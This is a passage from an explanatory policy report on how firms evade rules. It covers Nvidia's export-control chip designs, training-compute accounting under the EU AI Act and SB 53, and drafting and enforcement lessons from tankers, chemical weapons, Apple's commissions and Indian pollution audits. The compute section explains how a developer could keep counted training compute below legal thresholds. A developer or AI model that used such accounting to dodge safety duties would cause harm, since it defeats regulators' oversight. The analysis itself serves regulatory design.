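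On its first page, the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws suit the case better. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so the state can challenge misleading assurances about safety without proving that a critical safety incident occurred. The word "unlawful" may also allow the state to rely on breaches of other statutes. Under nuisance law, a court can order a company to end a danger to the public. SB 53 provides only financial penalties for breaking a framework or failing to report, and $1 million is a small sum for OpenAI.

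SB 53 left this option open. Under its final provisions, its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A developer that satisfies every definition in SB 53 can therefore still be liable under a broader standard, much as a taxpayer whose scheme fits a specific provision can still lose under a general anti-avoidance rule. As in tax, the drawback is less certainty about what the law requires. Neither older law specifies how secure a test environment must be, so OpenAI could argue that the state is inventing the requirement after the event. That argument would not excuse any false statements about safety that the state can prove OpenAI made.

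The state's claims are allegations, and the case was less than three weeks old in early December 2026.

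## How have limits on AI chips and training compute been avoided?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show how developers will adapt to it. The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, so chip makers and officials have already responded to each other several times.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, sets the limits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they were meant to keep China from using large AI systems to develop weapons. Officials cannot easily see what a buyer does with a chip, so the rules use the chip's technical specifications as a proxy.

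### The A800 and H800

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. The 2022 rule therefore covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at communicating with other chips. eeNews Europe gave the thresholds as 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. BIS now expresses the arithmetic threshold as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The 2022 threshold was therefore a TPP of 4,800 (600 × 8).

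Nvidia's A100, a leading chip for AI data centres, reached both thresholds. Nvidia only had to get below one, so it cut the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing power the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from its faster H100 in the same way. Nvidia had been expecting about $400 million of Chinese sales in one quarter when the government first restricted these chips, according to Fortune (2023).

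An Nvidia spokesperson defended the A800 to Reuters, saying that it "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). The second point distinguishes the A800 from Volkswagen's diesels, because the chip performed the same in a Chinese data centre as on its specification sheet. A published threshold also defines what a company may sell. BIS could have banned all AI chips but chose not to, and CSET describes the new chips as legal.

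BIS nevertheless concluded that chips like these could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The A800 and H800 therefore fit the definition of creative compliance fairly well, although Nvidia acted openly and BIS responded by changing the rule. AMD, Nvidia's American rival, also designed chips just below the thresholds, and the Chinese memory maker Changxin reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall below the 2022 limits.

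### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of transfer speed and added one that it said would "preempt future workarounds", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. The new measure, performance density, is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processing circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it met either of two conditions:

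- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

BIS was probably worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers. Lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have addressed that, but also covered gaming chips and obsolete data-centre chips. Density separates new designs from old ones. It also makes it pointless to split a powerful chip into smaller ones, since each has less processing power but the same density. If a maker puts several chips on one circuit board, BIS counts them together.

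BIS also added a band of chips below these limits. Before exporting one to China, a seller had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for a decision. The band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next main chip for China, the H20, was an H100 with fewer working cores. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. Disabling cores lowers the TPP, and it also lowers the density because the idle area still counts. The H20's reported TPP is about 2,370, so its density is about 2.9. Both are just low enough to avoid even the notification requirement.

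| Limit | Chip sold to China | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: TPP of 4,800 and transfer rate of 600 GB/s, if a chip reaches both | A800 and H800: full processing power, 400 GB/s | Dropped the transfer test in 2023 |
| October 2023: TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; notification band below | H20: TPP about 2,370, density about 2.9 | Required a licence in spring 2025, then approved sales that summer |
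| January 2026: licences possible below a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200: TPP about 15,800, memory bandwidth 4,800 GB/s | Attached conditions to each licence |

The H20 is a weaker example of creative compliance than the A800, because BIS had said it was worried about training advanced models, and Nvidia had cut about 85 per cent of the H100's processing power. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and Nvidia kept that high. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for inference (running a model after training), so the H20 was much more useful than one would expect from its TPP, in a way BIS had not tried to prevent.

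### Washington changes its mind

By August 2025 the US government had approved H20 sales on condition that it received 15 per cent of the proceeds. China then raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

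Under the rule that followed in January 2026, BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The H200 easily meets the rule's technical limits, which the law firm Gibson Dunn lists. The conditions do more to restrain sales. An exporter must show that the total TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This cap limits purchases of weaker chips in large numbers, which a limit on each chip's performance cannot do. The Bureau of Industry and Security rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list any remote users in China and seven other places.

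With a licence, a company can now sell China a chip with more than three times the TPP that required a licence in 2022. Whether Nvidia's earlier chips defeated the purpose of the controls therefore depends on which year's policy you judge them by. The A800 defeated the purpose of the 2022 policy, but selling it would be unremarkable under the policy of 2026.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting time on them in another country and receiving only the results. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

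Officials knew about this gap. BIS asked for comments on cloud providers in October 2023, and CSET expected new restrictions within about a year. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited such access through a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The gap stayed open until 19 November 2026.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo. A centre that starts providing such a service later also needs a licence, and a centre that already provided it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

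"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed for a year, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, almost enough to train a model at the EU's 10^25 threshold.

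An operator might try to stay below 12 million at each of several sites, but the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and work over a network as a single unit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Splitting would probably help less with training than with inference, because the chips training one model have to communicate, so their sites might count as linked. For inference, each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

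Companies could also misuse the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees. The same chips can often run a recommender system or train a language model, so officials will have to rely on what operators know and report about their customers' work. The rule is too new to show whether such misuse will happen. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the new rule may not have settled that question.

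### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

Until late 2023, a Chinese company could avoid the chip controls by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. Since then, the controls have applied to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement remained in force, despite its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

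Ownership matters more for the Entity List, a separate list of organisations that need a licence for many other American goods, including chip-making tools. The list has traditionally covered only the companies it names. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly transferred research teams and technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, which could then buy from American suppliers again. The sale was genuine, but the buyer obtained technology that the listing was meant to restrict.

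BIS tried to close this gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies that listed entities owned by 50 per cent or more. Unlike the British definition behind the orphan subsidiary, the rule would have covered a 50-50 company, but a listed owner could still have avoided it by reducing its stake to 49 per cent. After six weeks the United States suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending its export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary can remain outside the Entity List's restrictions even if a listed company owns all of it, although the headquarters rule still applies to advanced chips.

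### Smuggling and other open breaches

Shipping controlled chips to China through a front company, or lying about the buyer, breaks the export rules outright. The November 2026 rule addresses this separately by requiring licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports.

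The chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 to charges over sales to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. In May 2025, BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of American controls, though this is a regulator's assessment, not a court's finding. According to CSET, chip factories are vulnerable to such conduct because they cannot check incoming designs against the performance limits and rely largely on what customers tell them.

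### What counts as training compute

Rules on AI models rely on a different proxy, the number of operations used in training. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The threshold in SB 53 is 10^26 operations. Whether a model crosses either threshold therefore depends on which operations its developer has to count.

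Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that loose accounting would invite "creative compliance". One of their examples is distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. DeepSeek was not trying to stay under a legal threshold, but a developer could use the same accounting to do so.

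Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for the teacher model and for abandoned training runs. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, recommends leaving out abandoned branches. This is reasonable in that an abandoned run may add nothing to the final model's abilities, and compute is useful to regulators only as a proxy for those abilities. But a developer that trains several versions and keeps the best one gains from the others, just as Meta gained from testing many variants on Chatbot Arena.

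Reusing earlier models raises a similar problem. Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind an open model that a developer downloads from someone else, since anyone can use the model and the amount of compute used to train it is often unknown. That exemption would let a developer publish its own half-trained model, then resume training with the count reset to zero. They would therefore still count the compute behind any model the same developer had released recently, for example in the previous six months. They also treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, so that partners cannot stay below the limit by each doing part of the training.

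The laws already close some of these routes. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes a developer later makes to a model. The AI Act's preamble includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training material that another model writes). Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rough test, only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. This creates another threshold, and Casper and colleagues note that modest further training can substantially change what a capable model can do.

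Neither threshold counts the computing power that customers use after release. A model can often do better if it works for longer or makes several attempts, as the strongest models did on OWE-Bench. Two models with the same training compute can therefore pose different risks, depending on how much computing power customers use to run them.

### One model, counted four ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it adjusts in training) on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

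6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer then fine-tunes the model. The model's training text includes a trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 500 billion parameters, using about two operations per parameter for each token. The developer had earlier trained the teacher model on 20 trillion tokens and had also abandoned one early training run of the new model.

| Work | FLOP (× 10^24) | Running total (× 10^24) |
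|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Teacher writes the synthetic data | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Abandoned run | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| Training the teacher | 60.0 | 72.1 |

The EU threshold is 10 on this scale. A developer that counts only the training of the final model gets 9.6, just below the threshold. Adding the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the AI Act's preamble requires, puts the same model above it. The full count that Casper and colleagues favour is seven times the EU threshold but still below California's.

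The teacher model is itself above the EU's training compute threshold, so a developer that sold it in Europe would have the extra duties for that model. If the developer only used the teacher internally, the AI Act might not apply to it. In that case, only the smaller model's training compute would matter.

### Is there bunching below the thresholds?

A threshold that triggers many duties at once gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, as the window tax did for householders. Casper and colleagues describe this incentive but give no example of a developer acting on it. Bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 is therefore still a prediction, without the kind of evidence that exists for the window tax.

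Deliberately keeping training compute just under a threshold would also be hard to detect. Oates and Schwab had assessors' window counts for hundreds of houses, but few AI models come near either threshold, and developers often keep their training compute secret. Outside estimates are usually too rough to distinguish 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP from 10.6 × 10^24. A developer may also choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, rather than to stay under a threshold.

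A developer has less to gain from staying just below the EU's compute threshold, because the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. SB 53 gives regulators no equivalent power, so it doesn't cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is.

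## Which ways of drafting a rule made evasion hard?

The best way to compare two drafting approaches is to apply both to the same firms in the same years for the same purpose. This rarely happens, but it did with oil tankers.

### Oil tankers: discharge limits and required equipment

After a tanker delivers its cargo, about 0.4 per cent of the oil sticks to the inside of its tanks. Captains used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others, and pump the oily mixture into the sea before reaching the next port. An average tanker discharged 400 tons of oil this way on a single voyage, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995).

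MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, used two kinds of rule against oil pollution. The first limited what captains could discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, the discharge could leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil a mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. For a tanker with a capacity of 100,000 tons, that was less than 7 tons.

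Second, MARPOL required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so ballast never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, and those built after 1982 needed both.

Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage. Handling oil carefully to meet the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage, although the saving went to the cargo's owner. The industry therefore preferred the discharge limits, but Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule. Surveys in the 1970s had put average discharges at several times the 1/15,000 limit that governments first agreed in 1969. By the early 1990s, more than nine in ten tankers had the equipment that MARPOL prescribed for their age.

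Both rules were precise, but the equipment rule was much easier to check. A pilot who spots an oil slick can't measure litres per mile, and at night may not see the slick at all. Beyond the coastal zone, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit, and many of those countries had little interest in prosecuting. The equipment stayed on the ship, where inspectors in any port could look for it, and the port's government could detain a ship that lacked it. To leave it out, an owner would also have needed the cooperation of a shipbuilder, an insurer and the private body that certified the ship. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) attributes the success to rules that coerced compliance "by preventing most violations".

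Mitchell later warned, in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, that a treaty may look effective because it dealt with an easier problem. This matters less here because both rules dealt with the same oil from the same ships. But captains who exceeded the discharge limits violated MARPOL outright, so the comparison is better evidence about outright violations than about creative compliance.

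Equipment also has to be hard to bypass. Segregated tanks keep oil and ballast apart whatever the crew does. Ships carry separators for the oily water that collects in engine rooms, but some crews bypass them with a hose known as a "magic pipe". Princess Cruise Lines agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million over such a case. Volkswagen's diesels had emission controls, but their software turned the controls down on the road.

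Shipping states objected that the discharge limits could protect the sea just as well for less money. They accepted the equipment rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

### Chemical weapons: a purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients used to make them, as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. A chemical therefore doesn't have to be on a list to count as a weapon. The convention does have lists, called schedules, but they determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. Costanzi Research notes that these duties are particularly strict for chemicals on Schedule 1.

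The Novichok nerve agents show why the broad definition matters. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who exposed the programme, said that its scientists had designed some of the ingredients to pass as ordinary agricultural chemicals. No Novichok was on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. If the convention had banned only listed chemicals, the state responsible could have argued that the agent was legal. The actual definition ruled out that argument, because assassination is not a permitted purpose. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and did not claim that such an attack would have been lawful.

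The definition also covers chlorine, which no government could put on a strict list because water companies and factories use so much of it. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on two towns in 2018. The definition removed a legal excuse for using chlorine, but it did not prevent the attacks.

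Updating the list took much longer than applying the definition. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks in October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The organisation's executive council approved the proposal in January 2019, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. Any member then had 90 days to object and force a decision by all members, according to the Arms Control Association. The full membership adopted the change on 27 November 2019, along with a second set of additions in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The two sets covered five families of compounds and were the first additions since 1997, according to Chemistry World. They took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack in Salisbury. Novichoks were already illegal as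 weapons, but until then they were not subject to the Schedule 1 declaration and inspection duties.

A definition based on purpose can still be evaded through the purposes it permits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could present this as police work. The convention's members did not declare until 2021 that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

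### Apple and the 27 per cent commission

Some laws expressly forbid circumvention. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 places duties on very large online platforms, which it identifies partly by thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13, as quoted in Prighter's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention*, says a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to avoid those thresholds. If a company tries, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper, which makes the duties apply. The law firm Glade Michel Wirtz points to Article 13(4), which more broadly forbids "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance" with the main duties.

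An American court order without such a clause led to a long dispute. Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, had sued Apple over its App Store rules. Apple took up to 30 per cent of digital purchases made inside apps and barred developers from directing customers to cheaper ways to pay. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that directed customers to other ways to pay. According to the Federalist Society, her order was 75 words long and did not mention commissions.

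When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a 27 per cent commission on purchases made within seven days of a customer following one. According to the appeal court's opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), Apple arrived at this plan by combining parts of two proposals its staff had considered. The first charged no commission but restricted the links, and the second charged 27 per cent and lifted most of the restrictions. Apple took the restrictions from the first and the commission from the second.

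Suppose a customer spends $10. At Apple's standard rate, the developer keeps $7.00 from a purchase inside the app. If the customer follows a link and buys outside the app, Apple takes $2.70. If processing the payment costs another 40 cents, the developer keeps $6.90, less than from the in-app purchase. If one customer in ten gives up before paying, the developer's average falls to $6.21 per customer. Apple had studied how many customers would have to give up before developers lost money by using links.

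Apple's other restrictions made customers more likely to give up. Buttons had to match the background, so they were invisible, and the text had to follow one of five templates. Developers could not place a link on a page where customers bought things through Apple. Customers who clicked a link saw a full-screen warning. Staff had chosen the words "external website" for it because they sounded "scary". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that any developer had used the links and paid the commission.

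On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in contempt of court and barred it from charging any commission on purchases outside its apps. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the contempt finding that December. It based much of its reasoning on the order's wording. "Prohibit" can mean "severely hinder", so a commission high enough to stop developers from using links could count as prohibiting them. Apple also broke the letter of the order with its invisible buttons and compulsory templates. For the remaining restrictions, the judges assumed that Apple had obeyed the letter, but held that it had broken an "implicit command to refrain from action designed to defeat" the order. They cited a 1949 case in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a defendant could otherwise answer each new order with a new plan that the order did not mention.

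The Ninth Circuit limited the punishment. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it considered a total ban on commissions "more like a punitive criminal contempt sanction" and sent the matter back to Gonzalez Rogers to decide what Apple could charge. Apple proposed a 15 per cent commission in August 2026, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a court can punish a party for violating an order's "spirit" when the order is silent about the conduct (*Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). It will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. Apple says it should not be punished on that basis. Epic replies that Apple's approach would mean "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The federal government supports neither side but also rejects the "spirit" test (AppleInsider, *Amicus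 briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments*, 2026). Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia support Epic (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). Even if Apple wins on this point, the findings about the buttons and templates might survive, because they rest on the order's wording.

The EU's drafters had been more specific. Article 5(4) of the Digital Markets Act requires platforms to let developers promote outside offers "free of charge". In April 2025, a week before the American contempt ruling, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking that article. Apple challenged the fine and replaced its terms with a new set of fees. The explicit words made Apple's position harder to defend, but Apple could still dispute which fees they covered. Because the Commission relied on a specific duty, its decision is weak evidence about how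 well Article 13, the Act's express ban on circumvention, works. Such a ban at least warns companies that courts may look beyond the detailed duties. Apple says the American order gave no such warning.

### Updating the rules quickly

Drafters can also plan for firms finding gaps by making the rule easy to change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a fast procedure for tightening its limits. It originally required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to stop using these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

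Governments can use "adjustments" to tighten the timetable for substances that the Montreal Protocol already controls. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. An adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. Under most treaties, a change binds only the countries that ratify it.

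The fast procedure does not apply to new substances. When industry replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, governments needed a formal amendment to control the new chemicals. They agreed on one in 2016, and the United States ratified it in 2022. The protocol also exempts CFCs that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Emissions of several CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020, probably in part because of leaks from such production.

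The protocol has ended nearly all non-exempt production of the substances it controls, but the adjustments are only part of the reason. Substitutes turned out to be affordable, a fund helped poorer countries switch, and members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Faster updates also do little to stop secret breaches. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though countries should have stopped making it by 2010. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

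Another drawback of rules that an agency can tighten quickly is that they are usually just as easy to loosen. Under the American chip controls, BIS took a year to respond to the A800, which is quick by treaty standards, but by 2026 it was licensing much more powerful chips. The Montreal Protocol's voting requirements offer some protection against this, because no single government can make an adjustment.

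### Slopes instead of cliffs

Households bunched just below the window tax's thresholds partly because crossing one changed the rate on every window. If the tax had charged 6 pence only on windows beyond the ninth, far fewer households would have had a reason to stop at exactly nine.

Until December 2014, Britain's tax on house purchases was designed like the window tax. A buyer paid 1 per cent of the whole price at £250,000 and 3 per cent just above it, so one extra pound raised the tax from £2,500 to about £7,500. In *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes* (2018), Michael Best and Henrik Kleven found that sales bunched strongly just below such thresholds. When the government temporarily moved the lowest threshold in 2008, the bunching moved with it within months, which is hard to explain by a preference for round numbers. The 2014 reform applied each rate only to the part of the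 price above its threshold, so an extra pound above £250,000 then added 5 pence to the tax.

A smooth scale doesn't help much if the proxy is easy to change. Even if the window tax had risen smoothly, some householders would have bricked up windows. Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, in steps. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) that makers had added weight, typically about 110 kilograms, to about a tenth of cars to reach an easier target. With a smooth scale, car weights would no longer cluster at the steps, but every extra kilogram would still make the target easier to meet.

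A rule is harder to evade when firms can't easily change the proxy it measures without also changing what the regulator cares about. Nvidia met the 2022 chip rule just by slowing a chip's connections, but to meet the 2023 rule it had to give up most of the chip's processing power. The 2023 rule also set lower limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy.

Some duties cannot increase gradually, because a company either files an incident report or doesn't. Legislators could still introduce different duties at different thresholds, so that less depends on any one of them. But this would make the law more complicated and give firms more thresholds to dispute.

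### Do broad standards work better than detailed rules?

McBarnet's interviews suggested that exact definitions help people get around rules. The best-known evidence that broad standards can also be more consistent comes from nursing homes. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared the United States, where inspectors applied more than 500 federal requirements plus state ones, with Australia, which had introduced 31 broad standards in the late 1980s. The Australian standards concerned results for residents, such as whether a home respected their privacy and felt homelike.

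The Braithwaites found that Australian ratings were more reliable than American ones, although one would expect inspectors to disagree more about whether a home is "homelike" than about a specific requirement. An inspector cannot check 500 things properly on one visit, so each American inspector concentrated on some of them, and a home's result depended on who came. The Australians had only 31 standards, so they could consider all of them and discuss the difficult ones with staff and residents. A long list also lets a home meet the requirements without serving their purpose. For example, it can hold the required activities while half the residents are asleep in their chairs.

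In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite turned this into a more general theory. He argues that precise rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple, stable and involves little money, but that broad principles give more when it is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests. He would make the principles binding and add detailed rules as guidance, so a firm could not defend itself merely by showing it had followed them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure, although its schedules impose duties of their own.

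The nursing-home study measured whether inspectors agreed, not how often homes evaded the rules. The two countries also differed in their inspectors and legal culture, as well as in the number and vagueness of their standards. A shorter list of precise rules might also have improved agreement, since a rule's precision is distinct from its level of detail, as Kaplow points out. Broad standards did not guarantee good care either. An Australian royal commission reported in 2021 that substandard care was widespread. By then, the country had replaced the standards the Braithwaites studied with other broad ones.

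Broad standards don't always work better than precise rules. The tanker equipment requirement was as precise as any rule discussed here, and it worked very well because the equipment was easy to see and did much of what the drafters wanted. Broad standards are more useful where no such equipment or measurement exists, or where firms can easily redesign what they do.

### What vagueness costs

Broad wording gives officials discretion, which they may use unevenly. It also creates the uncertainty that tax advisers complained about, which is worst when violations are punished. US federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts "in reasonable detail". Apple argued that punishing it for breaking the spirit of an order violated that requirement. The Ninth Circuit answered that the order was specific enough and did not have to list every way of getting around it.

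A vague rule with a fixed penalty can also deter lawful activity while failing to deter evasion. Suppose a small firm would earn £10,000 from a lawful product but sees a 20 per cent chance that a court will wrongly find it unlawful and impose a £60,000 penalty. The expected penalty is £12,000, so the firm drops the product. A large firm that would earn £100,000 from defeating the rule's purpose may go ahead despite an 80 per cent chance of the same penalty, because its expected penalty is only £48,000.

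Drafters can reduce these problems without going back to a purely literal rule. They can publish examples of acceptable conduct or offer rulings in advance. They can also require officials to show that a firm's reading was unreasonable, as Britain's general anti-abuse rule does, or have judges test conduct against the actor's stated objectives, as in the whaling case. California's unfair competition law is broader than SB 53 but gives developers much less guidance.

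The table ranks drafting features roughly by how good the evidence for them is.

| Feature | Route it mainly blocks | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require equipment that is easy to inspect and hard to remove or bypass | Performing for the test; hidden breaches | Strong: two rules for the same tankers | Higher cost; ties firms to one technology |
| Replace cliffs with slopes | Staying just under a threshold | Strong for bunching: British house sales | More complicated; unsuitable for some duties |
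| Use a proxy that is costly to change | Staying just under a threshold | Fairly strong: Japanese car weights; suggestive for chips | May be harder to measure |
| Define by purpose and add a list | Changing category | Moderate: Novichoks and chlorine | Disputes over intent and permitted purposes |
| Make updates quick | New substitutes and redesigned products | Moderate: Montreal Protocol, with other causes | Less stability; easy to loosen |
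| Make broad principles binding and use details as guidance | Changing category; compliance on paper | Suggestive: nursing homes | Needs skilled inspectors; gives them discretion |
| Forbid circumvention expressly | Splitting services; burdening what a firm must allow | Limited: few rulings on Article 13; Apple's American case is pending | Uncertainty about what counts |

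## Which ways of enforcing a rule made evasion hard?

The equipment rule for oil tankers worked partly because inspectors in any port could check it. Most rules are harder to check. How well checking works depends on who takes the measurements, who pays them, whether the firm knows when the measurements will happen, and what happens to a firm that fails. An experiment in India changed several of these at once without changing the pollution limits.

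### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution board. The board can strike off auditors who file false reports, but factories could shop around for a lenient one. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the samples.

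Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
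- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated auditors' readings at factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The table shows the share of particle readings just within the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

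| Factories | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

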